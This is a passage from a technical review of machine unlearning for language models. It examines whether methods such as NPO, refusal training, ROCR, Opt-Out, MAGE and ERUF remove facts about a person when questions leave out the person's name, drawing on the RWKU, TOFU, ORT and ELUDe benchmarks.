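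The average also hides surviving paths. The novels supply about 32 verified paths per target for Qwen, so a path score of 0.926 could mean that two are untouched, and someone looking for the fact needs only one. The search misses some paths, and it found none for 4% of Qwen's targets and 7% of Gemma's.

Results worsened as the number of targets grew, with Qwen's path score, averaged over the five methods, falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The first 50 targets have the most paths, so the number of targets may not be the only cause of the decline, but a company with thousands of removal requests would still have reason to worry. With LoRA, training on the targets alone made Qwen more confident about the supporting paths under three of the five methods. Adding the cut improved every score, though one remained slightly below zero.

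All these scores come from multiple-choice questions, each about one supporting fact. Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models relational questions after the removal, so the experiment shows how many of the facts needed for a deduction remain, but not whether a model would make the deduction.

### Facts that belong to somebody else

The smallest cut in the Aske family removes the fact that Liis is Ruben's sister. That fact doesn't mention Valmesk, and neither Ruben nor Liis asked for its removal. The SUITE benchmark by Peleg and colleagues, which also includes indirect questions, requires a model to keep every fact outside the forget target. By that standard, a model fails if it loses the fact about Ruben's sister, even if the loss protects his mother.

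The figures for nearby answers don't include this harm, because Wang and colleagues left all supporting facts out of that measure. On Qwen, the cut deliberately removed 136 facts in addition to the 100 targets. The fall in nearby answers from 88.5% to 74.5% under gradient ascent was an additional loss.

Wang and colleagues would reply that a model that keeps the supporting facts also keeps the secret, and for a single fact this is right. If a model keeps the marriage, both of Liis's relations and Ruben's father, it has kept the answer to who Ruben's mother is, however it answers the direct question. Someone has to decide which of those facts matters least, and a model's confidence is a poor guide because it measures how well the model has learned a fact, not whose fact it is.

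The harm to relatives could be smaller if the weight assigned to removing each fact took that harm into account. Every path to Valmesk has to end in a fact that mentions her, so every path can be broken there. In the example, that means removing her marriage to Henrik and the fact that she is Liis's mother, for a total weight of 1.4 instead of 1.1. The model would keep the fact that Ruben and Liis are siblings. A developer could get this result by giving a very high weight to facts that don't involve Valmesk, though Wang and colleagues didn't try it. The model would still lose who Henrik's wife and Liis's mother are, because each of those facts is about two people.

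When the request covers everything about Valmesk, the conflict is narrower, since all the facts that mention her are already targets. But such a request can miss knowledge that the model learned without her name. A review might say that the author of *The Tin Cartographer* was born in Tartu, and the model may have linked the novel directly to the town rather than through her. A search that starts from "Teodora Valmesk" would be unlikely to find that link, but the question "Where was the author of *The Tin Cartographer* born?" could reveal it.

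## Indirect questions about 200 famous people: the RWKU benchmark

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) contains 13,131 questions about 200 famous people, including some that ask for the person's name or refer to the person in another way. The paper mostly reports results for these together with seven other kinds of question, so the averages may not show whether the questions that leave out the name got past the removal.

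### Only a name to start from

Jin and colleagues chose the 200 people with the most Wikipedia views from a public ranking of fame. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, left celebrities out of their Wikipedia test. As with the famous novelist discussed earlier, high scores before removal make indirect questions easier to test, but the results may not apply to a private individual.

A developer who uses RWKU gets the person's name, a one-line description and the original model, but no forget set. Jin and colleagues leave it out because handing over private text for the removal could leak it a second time, and because nobody can find every training document that taught the model a fact. They suggest having the model write short biographies of the person and using those as the forget set.

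The questions come in three levels:

| Level | Questions | Average per person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 3,268 | 16.3 | Stephen King was born in ___, Maine. |
| Direct question | 2,879 | 14.4 | What pseudonym has Stephen King published under? |
| Adversarial | 6,984 | 34.9 | Who is the great-granddaughter of Conrad Hilton? |

GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages, and the researchers kept those that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Another 11,379 questions cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep. After forgetting Stephen King, for instance, the model should no longer be able to name the writer of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

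The score for an answer is ROUGE-L recall, the largest share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order, even if other words come between them. A wrong answer to a reverse question can score highly. After NPO had removed Paris Hilton, Llama 3 answered the question about Conrad Hilton's great-granddaughter with "Paris Bennett" and then repeated Conrad Hilton's name. "Paris" and "Hilton" appear in the right order, so by this definition the wrong answer scores 100%.

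### Reverse and synonym questions

The adversarial level has nine types of question. In the reverse type, the question gives information about the person and the answer is the person's name, as with Paris Hilton. The synonym type replaces important words, for example by using an alias for a person or an abbreviation for a place. The other seven mainly change what surrounds the question, such as its instructions, background information, answer options or language.

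The published examples don't always fit these definitions. One labelled as a reverse question names Stephen King and asks who wrote *Lord of the Flies*, an early influence on him. A model that has forgotten King should arguably still know that the answer is William Golding, but answering correctly would count as a failure to forget King. The synonym example asks for the pen name of the "mastermind behind 'The Stand'". This refers to King by description, so it doesn't test whether the model recognises him by an alias.

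Reverse questions also appear under other labels. For example, one question labeled as an added request is about which author links the films *Misery* and *The Shining*. Even a separate score for each type would therefore mix several ways of reaching the person.

The types also don't necessarily test the same facts. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 a passage and asked for one question of each type, without requiring all nine to use the same fact. If a model does worse on synonym questions than on direct ones, the cause could be the alias or a harder fact. Peleg and colleagues also object that the reverse and synonym questions aren't tied to specific facts.

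### Scores from 2024

Jin and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Both are small and have long been superseded, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers removed 100 people one at a time and averaged the results. Except for the first two rows, the numbers come from retraining the whole model on text it had generated itself:

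| Method | Llama 3: blanks | Llama 3: direct | Llama 3: adversarial | Llama 3: neighbours | Phi-3: direct | Phi-3: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 47.4 | 55.8 |
| Instruction to forget | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 | 16.9 | 27.3 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 |

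Refusal training made Llama 3 stop answering most direct questions, but its score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, so the facts were evidently still in the model. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 scored 15 points higher on adversarial questions than on direct ones, although the two scores had been almost equal before. On Phi-3 the gap after gradient ascent was 12 points, but 8 of those points were already there before the removal.

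Jin and colleagues plot the nine types separately for Llama 3. They report that four types, including reverse questions but not synonym questions, worked well at bringing out removed knowledge. This is some evidence that a model can still answer reverse questions after removal, though the mixed labels weaken that evidence. In the Paris Hilton example, the model still gave her name after gradient ascent but declined to answer after refusal training.

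The adversarial average can hide a complete failure on reverse questions. Suppose a method lowers scores on the other eight question types to 20 but leaves reverse questions at 77.7. If all nine types are equally common, the average is 26.4, close to NPO's actual score on Llama 3.

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues retrained only four adjacent layers at a time. Retraining the earliest layers removed more knowledge of the person without affecting neighbouring facts. This fits the finding by Geva and colleagues that early layers assemble facts about a subject at the position of its name. If retraining works by disrupting that step, it may be less effective on questions that omit the name. Removing many people at once was harder, and gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 people.

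### Invented authors in TOFU

RWKU offers no comparison with a model trained without text about Stephen King. TOFU allows such a comparison because its 200 authors are invented and, as *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, absent from pre-training data.

TOFU's 4,000 questions cover details such as an author's birthplace, parents, awards and books. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) notes that the benchmark also has paraphrased versions for evaluation, so it can test whether forgetting carries over to new wording. Another 100 questions about real authors and 117 about the world measure whether unlearning damages other knowledge. In 2024, Maini and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried unlearned effectively.

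Some TOFU questions leave out the author's name, although GPT-4 had instructions to include it. One asks for the full name of an author born in Tehran on a certain date. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) splits the questions that ask for full names from the rest of a ten-author forget set, so researchers can score them separately.

A low score on these questions is still weak evidence that removal by name carries over to the reverse direction, because the questions belong to the forget set and the method trains on them directly. A better test would leave them out of the removal and ask them only afterwards. The original model was also trained to go from the description to the name, which avoids the reversal curse but makes the invented authors unlike most real people. Aliases and relatives are limited to those that the 20 answers about each author mention.

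### The same fact in another format

Forgetting can depend on the format of the question, even when the question includes the person's name. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) extends RWKU's procedure into a benchmark called ORT, which also covers 200 famous people. ORT has four formats: direct questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, multiple-choice questions, and questions whose answer the model must spell letter by letter. The multiple-choice questions test the same knowledge as the fill-in-the-blank ones, and the spelling questions test the same knowledge as the direct ones, so a difference between formats is easier to interpret than in RWKU.

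The scores are the probability that Llama 3 8B gives to the correct answer, in per cent:

| Method | Direct | Blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 |
| NPO | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 35.1 |
| Refusal training | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
| ROCR | 13.1 | 31.3 | 54.0 | 30.3 |

Refusal training cut the probability by 58% on direct questions, the format used in training, but by under 6% on multiple choice. It also cut the probability by 48% on direct questions about things the model should have kept. Much of the apparent forgetting was probably a general tendency to refuse questions.

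The multiple-choice figures somewhat understate how much was removed. With four options, a model with no information about the person should still give the right letter a probability of about 25%, so only 46.5 of the original 71.5 points could be lost. Gradient ascent removed 31% of those 46.5 points, compared with 42% on direct questions. Refusal training removed only 9%, so its effect still depends heavily on the question format.

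ROCR is the method that Ye and colleagues propose as a remedy. It edits one MLP layer so that the model treats one person's name as another's, for example "Stephen King" as "Donald Trump". Let $k$ be the average activation inside that layer at the last token of King's name, $v$ the layer's usual output for it, and $h_K$ and $h_T$ the model's internal states for King and Trump. The edit looks for new weights $\hat{W}$ such that

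$$\hat{W}k \approx v + (h_T - h_K),$$

while leaving the layer's output for other inputs as unchanged as possible. It takes about 21 seconds and did better than the other methods in all four formats on Llama 3.

It does this by acting on the name, which appears in every published example question. ORT has no reverse or alias questions, so the results don't show what happens when the name is missing. The edited model also describes King as a former US president, so it makes up false answers much as the Harry Potter model did.

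### Forgetting what the model knows

A removal can work only on facts that someone included in the forget set, whatever the format. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, examined what happens when the forget set doesn't match the model's knowledge. They chose 20 TOFU authors and divided 15 facts about each into three equal groups. The model learned two groups, and the removal request covered one of them. A second version of the request also included the third group, which the model had never learned.

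These are the average probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave to the correct answers after 60 steps of gradient ascent:

| Facts | Before | Request covers known facts only | Request also covers unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

With the first request, the model's recall of the omitted facts about the removed authors fell hardly more than its recall of facts about everyone else. The model lost particular facts and some general ability, but the damage wasn't concentrated on those authors. Adding unknown facts made the general damage much worse.

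Kim and colleagues explain this with gradients, which give the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights. If $g_R$, $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the gradients for requested facts, omitted facts and facts about other authors, and $\eta$ is the step size, the extra forgetting of omitted facts after one step is approximately

$$\eta\left(\langle g_R, g_O\rangle - \langle g_R, g_N\rangle\right).$$

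Each term in angle brackets measures how closely the directions of two pushes match. The difference stayed near zero, so sharing an author gave the omitted facts almost no additional push. This test used one method, and the model had learned the facts as isolated questions. Facts about a real person, learned from connected texts, may be more closely linked.

Their remedy, CONFS, prompts the model to list facts about a person and follows up on the details. GPT-4o turns the output into question-answer pairs. The model then answers each question several times, and CONFS drops the questions where the model's replies tend to contradict the recorded answer. For the 20 authors, CONFS produced 300 questions and recovered 37.8% of the original facts. A forget set built in RWKU's style had 4,000 questions but recovered only 15.8%. The scoring was strict, and CONFS often recovered part of a fact that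 was counted as missed. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well RWKU's approach covers celebrities, because models contain far more information about them.

CONFS still begins with the person's name, and its questions are about facts such as where Behrouz Rohani lives and what he does. TOFU includes the reverse question of which author was born in Tehran on a given date. CONFS could find an alias if the model lists one, but it may miss knowledge that the model connects only with a book or a relative.

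### What later RWKU results leave out

It is hard to tell from later work whether the indirect routes have become safer. Ye and colleagues report results for each of their formats separately but don't include RWKU's adversarial level. Kim and colleagues include it, but give one score for all nine types, averaged over ten people. The ERUF study, discussed later, includes a check on only four.

Kim and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B scored 0.615 on adversarial questions before removal. After gradient ascent it scored 0.104, both with RWKU's usual forget set and with CONFS. The choice of forget set mattered more for refusal training, after which the model scored 0.576 with the usual set and 0.502 with CONFS. Both scores are averages, and either could include a reverse question that the model always answers correctly.

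### Testing all five routes

For one person, a benchmark would need to start from a fixed list of facts and ask about each fact in four ways, referring to the person by name, by alias, by description and through a relative. Reverse questions need more care, because a single fact rarely identifies only one person. Even "the great-granddaughter of Conrad Hilton" fits both Paris Hilton and her sister Nicky. The question has to combine enough facts to leave one answer, and the scorer has to check who the answer identifies instead of counting the words it shares with the correct answer.

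Researchers should ask the model every question before and after the removal, and shouldn't use any of the questions to train the removal. They should also ask about other people in the same five forms. Otherwise, a model that refuses every question about "the author of" something would appear to have forgotten the right person. Using invented people would allow a comparison with a model that never learned about them, but the training texts would need to include their aliases and relatives and state some facts in both directions. Tests on real people, both famous and obscure, would show whether the results carry over to them.

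RWKU has about 66 forget questions per person. If the adversarial questions are spread evenly across types, each type has only about four per person, so one lucky answer changes a score by about 25 points. Twenty questions on each of the five routes would make 100 per person. Publishing a score for each route alongside the average would then show which routes still lead to the person.

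## Removing everything about a person: entity-level unlearning

Kim and colleagues found that when a removal request covered only some of the facts about a TOFU author, the model kept the rest about as well as it kept facts about everybody else. People who ask for removal usually want everything about them removed, including facts they don't know the model has. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* that unlearning should target the person rather than a list of questions.

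### What the model knows and what the training covers

Ma and colleagues distinguish two sets. The target set $S_T$ is everything the model knows about the person, and the forget set $S_F$ is the material used to train the removal. An unlearning method $H$ changes the model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ using only the forget set, but the evaluation $E$ uses the target set:

$$\theta' = H(\theta, S_F), \qquad \text{score} = E(\theta', S_T).$$

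A developer who only has to remove a given list of facts can use that list as the forget set. Nobody can write down everything a model knows about a person, so to remove a whole person, the developer has to build a forget set and hope that its effect spreads to the facts it leaves out.

TOFU makes this testable because its authors are invented, so the 20 question-answer pairs about each one are the whole target set. Ma and colleagues removed 20 authors, one at a time, in two ways. They first trained on the 20 original pairs, as if the developer knew everything about the author. They then started again with 20 pairs that the model had generated from the author's name. For this second set, they discarded any question that didn't include the name and kept an answer only if the model confirmed it in all five checks.

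These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Forget quality, original pairs | Forget quality, generated pairs | Probability of right answer, original pairs | Probability of right answer, generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.030 | 0.030 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.174 | 0.101 | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| NPO with retain set | 0.525 | 0.088 | 3.4% | 50.8% |
| Refusal training with retain set | 0.298 | 0.277 | 34.9% | 37.6% |

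Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the model with one retrained without the author. A higher value means the two are harder to tell apart. With so few questions per author, the test can easily miss a real difference, so the probabilities are a useful check. By both measures, NPO did best with the complete set and worst with the generated one. The results of refusal training hardly depended on the forget set, but it left the right answers fairly probable.

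To find out why the generated sets did worse, Ma and colleagues measured their coverage. They matched each training pair to the most similar pair in the target set, using a measure of similarity in meaning. If $M(j)$ is the similarity of the best match for target pair $j$, or zero if nothing matched it, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S_T|}\sum_{j} M(j).$$

The generated sets had a coverage of 0.31. Replacing a quarter, half and three quarters of their pairs with original ones raised coverage to 0.45, 0.60 and 0.79, and forget quality rose too for most methods. General ability stayed about the same. Every set still had 20 pairs, so this is good evidence that the choice of facts matters, not just the amount of training.

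Generating more questions was a poor way to get the same improvement:

| Generated pairs | Coverage | Rounds of prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 6 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 17 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 36 |

Larger sets improved forgetting, but with every method except refusal training they also reduced the model's general ability, probably because they required more training steps.

Coverage in this sense counts the facts about a person but not the different ways to ask for them. The pair "Where was Teodora Valmesk born? Tartu" covers her birthplace completely, even if the model can still give it when asked about "Dora Quill" or the author of *The Tin Cartographer*. Most of the TOFU questions used for scoring also contain the author's name, so a method could do well on the whole target set without affecting the model's answers to questions that don't use the name.

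### Hundreds of questions about one person

There is no complete list of facts about a real person, but a developer can get closer to one by using a long text. For *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, ELUDe, from the Wikipedia pages of 20 very popular people. They used GPT-4o to generate as many questions and answers as it could from each paragraph. Removing duplicates left 15,651 forget samples, or about 780 per person.

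The dataset also includes neighbours, whose facts the model should keep. For each target, the researchers chose the ten people with the most viewed pages among those whose pages link to the target's page and are linked from it. Many were neighbours of more than one target, so the dataset has 144 different neighbours, with 90,954 retain samples.

Their method, Opt-Out, trains on both sets and adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights $\theta_0$:

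$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\, SW(\theta, \theta_0).$$

The penalty comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the cheapest way to rearrange one pile of material into another. The cost of that rearrangement is called the Wasserstein distance. Calculating it exactly for billions of weights would take too much memory, so Choi and colleagues use the sliced version $SW$, which projects the weights onto random lines and averages the distances found there. On a line, the cheapest plan matches values in sorted order. For $n$ values, with $\theta_{(i)}$ as the $i$-th smallest, the distance is

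$$W_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\theta_{(i)} - \theta_{0,(i)}\right|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose two weights, 0.1 and 0.5, swap values. The Euclidean distance between the old and new pairs is about 0.57, but the Wasserstein distance is zero because the set of values hasn't changed. The penalty therefore restrains changes in the overall distribution of the weights more than changes in any particular weight. Choi and colleagues hope that this lets the weights that matter for forgetting move further than the rest. The penalty contains no information about the person, so only the other two terms can determine which weights matter.

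They removed one person at a time and averaged the results over five people. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better:

| Model and method | Forgetting | Retention | Eight general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before removal | 45.5 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Instruction to refuse | 64.8 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| NPO alone | 89.7 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| NPO with retain set | 82.6 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Opt-Out | 87.8 | 46.6 | 63.3 |
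| Phi-3.5 Mini, before removal | 44.9 | 34.9 | 65.0 |
| NPO with retain set | 67.5 | 49.2 | 63.2 |
| Opt-Out | 76.5 | 49.4 | 63.4 |

The forgetting score combines the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and how much more likely the model is to give a true answer than a false one. Nearly all of the penalty's benefit was in the third measure. On Phi-3.5, the overlap was 9.2% without the penalty and 9.9% with it, so a reader of the model's answers would have noticed no improvement. Using optimal transport in particular also added little. A simpler penalty on the largest single change scored 86.3 for forgetting on Llama, compared with 87.8 for Opt-Out, and had slightly worse retention.

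The forgetting score is computed on the forget set itself, so it mainly measures whether the model lost what the training targeted. GPT-4o was instructed to refer to the person by name in every question and never by a pronoun, so both the training and the main test use only direct questions.

Choi and colleagues also tested nine types of attack adapted from RWKU, with 100 questions of each type per person. Some of the questions omit the person's usual name. One reverse question, about Cristiano Ronaldo, asks which footballer returned to Manchester United in 2021. Another question calls him "CR7" and asks what phrase he shouts when he celebrates. Choi and colleagues report strong forgetting across all nine types. The audit in the next section tests Opt-Out separately on questions without the name.

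### Making different wordings change together

A larger forget set is one way to make unlearning depend less on how a question is worded. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) instead use only about 70 prompts per person and try to make each one more effective. Earlier editing methods such as MEMIT compute a separate change for each prompt, and these changes can conflict. The model may then stop answering one wording of a question but still answer another.

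Consistency-aware editing has four steps:

1. Collect facts about the person from Wikidata, turn them into prompts, and have a language model paraphrase them.
2. Record the MLP activation at the last token of the person's name in each prompt, and keep the prompts that account for most of the variation.
3. For each remaining prompt, find a change to the model's internal state that makes a reply such as "Unknown" likely.
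4. Write these changes into the MLP weights of several layers, with a second term that protects the model's output for a large sample of Wikipedia facts.

The new part is in step 3. If $h_j$ is the model's state for prompt $j$ and $\delta_j$ the change to it, the method adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left\|(h_j + \delta_j) - \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=1}^{j-1}(h_k + \delta_k)\right\|^2.$$

This keeps each altered state close to the average of the earlier ones. Prompts about Jackie Chan's birthplace and about his films should then end up in nearly the same "unknown" state. Ideally, so should a question that wasn't among the 70.

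Han and colleagues tested the method on RWKU and, helpfully, published scores for each type of question. These are from intact and edited models, as percentages, and lower scores after editing mean more forgetting:

| Question type | Llama 3: before | Llama 3: MEMIT | Llama 3: new method | Llama 3.1: before | Llama 3.1: MEMIT | Llama 3.1: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 71.8 | 15.9 | 9.2 | 72.5 | 16.3 | 9.8 |
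| Synonym | 59.0 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 85.6 | 39.4 | 23.4 |
| Reverse | 88.0 | 47.5 | 29.6 | 93.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Multiple choice | 75.9 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 27.7 |

On Llama 3, the new method left about 13% of the original score on simple questions and 34% on reverse questions. The higher starting score explains only part of that difference. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because RWKU's labels are unreliable and its scoring gives credit for shared words, but the gap appears on both models and for MEMIT too. The reverse scores still fell a long way, even though the edit works at the tokens of the person's name and the prompts therefore have to contain it. Either the effect carried over to the reverse direction, or the edited models had become more likely to answer that they don't know in general.

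Han and colleagues concede that their method does relatively worse on questions that don't mention the name, such as synonym questions. The Llama 3.1 scores fit this, but on Llama 3 the synonym score was lower than the score for simple questions.

They also tried editing at the last token of the whole prompt, which might suit questions without the name better because every prompt has a last token. For ten people on Llama 3, the average score on forget questions was 14.2% with this edit and 12.9% with the edit at the name. The adversarial averages were almost the same, at 19.7% and 19.1%. But all the training prompts still contained the name, so this was a weak test of whether editing at the last token helps with nameless questions.

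### A forget set from the model's own memory

Wikipedia and Wikidata contain only what somebody has published there, and may have no entry for a private individual. Asking the person to list the private facts could leak them again, as Jin and colleagues warned, and a dishonest user could submit facts about somebody else. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called MAGE that needs only an anchor (the person's name or a one-line description) and gets everything else from the model.

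MAGE first prompts the model ten times for short statements about the person, and extracts the names, dates and other items mentioned. For well-known people, it keeps an item if at least two of the ten answers include it. It then prompts the model to explain how each of these items relates to the person, and adds the items mentioned in those answers. In the resulting graph, the link from item $u$ to item $v$ has strength $w(u,v)$, which is $v$'s share of all the mentions that $u$ produced.

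Random walks through the graph choose what to train on. From item $u$, the chance of moving to $v$ is proportional to

$$\frac{w(u,v)}{1 + \text{vis}(v)},$$

where $\text{vis}(v)$ is the number of earlier visits to $v$. The walks therefore favour what the model recalls most readily without returning to the same few items every time. Finally, the model turns each link on a walk into a statement and then a question with its answer. Building the graph took about 88 rounds of prompting per celebrity and 14 per TOFU author.

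The paper doesn't make clear whether the resulting questions are direct or reverse. Li and colleagues say the answer should identify the person, and give the example "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?", whose answer is Taylor Swift. That is a reverse question, and training on it would make her name less likely as an answer. But the prompt they publish for writing these questions requires the person's name in the question, which would make the questions direct.

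The graph could also pick up aliases by chance. Llama 3 8B listed "Taylor Alison Swift" among the items closest to Taylor Swift, while Llama 2 7B did not. Like CONFS, MAGE would miss a nickname that the model doesn't generate. It can also miss facts about relatives. For one TOFU author, it found his birthplace, a literary prize and several book titles, but not his parents' jobs, which the simpler method of Ma and colleagues did find.

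In their main RWKU experiments, Li and colleagues required the forget set to cover at least 90% of the graph, and removal became weaker when they relaxed this requirement. However, the graph contains only what the model recalled from the anchor, and the target set may be much larger.

They also checked whether false statements in the forget set did harm. They had GPT-4 mark each pair as correct or incorrect, then mixed the two in different proportions. The results of gradient ascent barely changed, even when every pair was wrong. One explanation is that the training acts mostly on the person's name or general topic rather than on individual facts. If so, covering more facts about Valmesk would do little to change the model's answer to a question that doesn't mention her. However, gradient ascent had a fairly weak effect in these experiments, which would also make any difference hard to detect.

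### The routes in training and in testing

All four papers aim to remove everything about a person, but their training data are much narrower:

| Work | Routes in training | Routes in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Direct | Mostly direct, a few reverse |
| Choi and colleagues | Direct | Direct, with alias and reverse questions among the attacks |
| Han and colleagues | Direct, in several wordings | Direct and reverse, with aliases and descriptions mixed together as synonyms |
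| Li and colleagues | Reverse or direct, depending on which account is right | Direct, with the other routes inside one adversarial average |

None of the tests has a separate category for relational questions such as "Where was the mother of the cellist Ruben Aske born?"

Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap in their sparse-autoencoder paper, where the forget set leaves out texts that never name the target. In practice, this narrows the goal from removing everything the model knows about the person to removing everything attached to the name.

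The obvious response is to add the other routes to the training data, but the evidence that this would help is indirect. Ma and colleagues found that a forget set works better when it covers more of the material being tested, and the same may be true of routes. None of these experiments tests this directly. A direct test would train one model on direct questions and another on all five routes, using the same facts about the same people, and then test both on aliases and descriptions that neither had seen.

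Covering every route would also take many questions. If a developer has 20 facts about Valmesk and refers to her in six ways (her name, one alias, two books and two relatives), that makes 120 questions, not counting reverse questions. The list of descriptions would still be incomplete.

### What other people lose

Even a forget set based on names contains facts about other people. ELUDe has a question about the occupation of Ronaldo's mother, and when Choi and colleagues checked one person's forget set by hand, they judged only 85.7% of the questions to be about that person. Questions that omit the name would increase this overlap. The name "Teodora Valmesk" hardly occurs outside facts about her, but "the mother of the cellist Ruben Aske" consists entirely of words that also occur in facts the model should keep about Ruben, cellists and mothers.

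RWKU's neighbour questions give some idea of the damage so far. Scores are percentages of the right answer's words, and a good method would lower the first number and leave the second alone:

| Model and method | About the person | About neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before removal | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| Consistency-aware editing | 15.9 | 72.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, before removal | 67.8 | 69.0 |
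| NPO, questions generated as in Ma and colleagues | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| NPO, forget set from RWKU | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| NPO, forget set from ELUDe | 36.9 | 45.3 |
| NPO, forget set from MAGE | 33.0 | 40.4 |

The Llama 3 rows are averages over 100 people and the Llama 2 rows over eight. Han and colleagues' method scored lower on neighbouring knowledge than the three other editing methods they tried, although they describe it as better at preserving that knowledge. On a subset of ten people, its neighbour score fell from 87.6 to 53.5.

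Li and colleagues kept the amount of training roughly equal across the four forget sets on Llama 2, but each improvement in forgetting still came with a further loss for neighbours. With the MAGE set, the score on the general trivia test TriviaQA also fell from 40.6 to 16.6. Much of the apparent removal in the last row is probably damage to the model's factual recall as a whole.

Refusal training can fail in a similar way. Ma and colleagues used it, with the complete set of facts, to remove one TOFU author. The overlap between the model's answers about other authors and the right answers then dropped from 98% to 8%. The model still assigned the right answers a probability of 72%, so it had evidently learned to refuse questions about authors in general. Ma and colleagues also found that facts learned through fine-tuning, as in TOFU, are easier to damage than facts from the original training,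 so the loss might be smaller for real people.

Training on facts about neighbours helps retention. When Choi and colleagues used only general instructions as the retain set, forgetting was about the same but retention was much worse. With neighbours included, the overlap between Llama 3.1's answers about them and the right answers was 62.0%, compared with 61.4% before removal. However, the model's score for favouring true answers over false ones fell from 50.7 to 40.0. These scores come from new questions about the same 144 people whose facts were in the training data. They don't show what happens to the model's knowledge of a relative who wasn't included, and a private person's relatives are unlikely to have popular Wikipedia pages.

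For nameless questions, the most useful retain examples would probably differ from a forget question in a single detail. A developer who trains the model to forget where Ruben Aske's mother was born could also train it to remember where his father was born. MAGE does something similar for reverse questions. Alongside the question about "Blank Space", it trains the model to name Ed Sheeran as the UK artist who put a hidden track called "New York" on an album. Replacing ordinary Wikipedia text with such examples raised the neighbour score by one to two points.

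## Asking without the name: an audit of five removal methods

Choi and colleagues reported strong forgetting with Opt-Out even on questions that leave out a person's usual name. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, asked Llama 3.1 8B such questions after removing musicians with Opt-Out and four other methods. Only their own method, ERUF, did well.

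In the January 2026 version of their paper, they called this method KIF and said they had not tested attempts to bring the knowledge back. In a May 2026 revision, they renamed it the Entity Representation Unlearning Framework (ERUF) and added the audit.

### How ERUF works

ERUF looks for a direction in the model's activations that marks one person, weakens it, and trains the effect into the weights. It takes four steps:

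1. Turn facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata into prompts. The dataset has 5,824 prompts, built from 604 facts about ten solo musicians and the band Queen. Some prompts ask for a fact, and others ask the model to confirm a true or false one.
2. Record the MLP activations for each prompt and average them over its tokens. The direction for a person is the average for prompts about them minus the average for other prompts, including those about the other musicians.
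3. Insert a small module called a capsule into selected layers. It weakens the part of the model's internal state that lies along the person's direction and leaves the rest alone.
4. Whenever a capsule activates, save the prompt, the weakened model's reply and the original model's factual reply. Then train a set of LoRA weights to prefer the weakened reply, and remove the capsule.

The strength of the capsule is

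$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha\,\sigma\big(k(z-\tau)\big),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the state exceeds its usual position along the direction, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The January version used $\tau = 3$ and $k = 1.6$, with $\alpha$ starting at −1. With those values the capsule cancels about 4% of the person's component at $z = 1$, half of it at $z = 3$ and 96% at $z = 5$.

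The training in step 4 also penalises the tokens of the name. If $V$ is a set of up to 12 of these tokens, the penalty for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\Big(1-\sum_{v\in V}p_\theta(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big).$$

If the name tokens have a combined probability of 50% at some position, the term for that position is 0.69, and if they have a combined probability of 1%, it is 0.01. Other terms penalise the original factual reply and limit changes to the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts.

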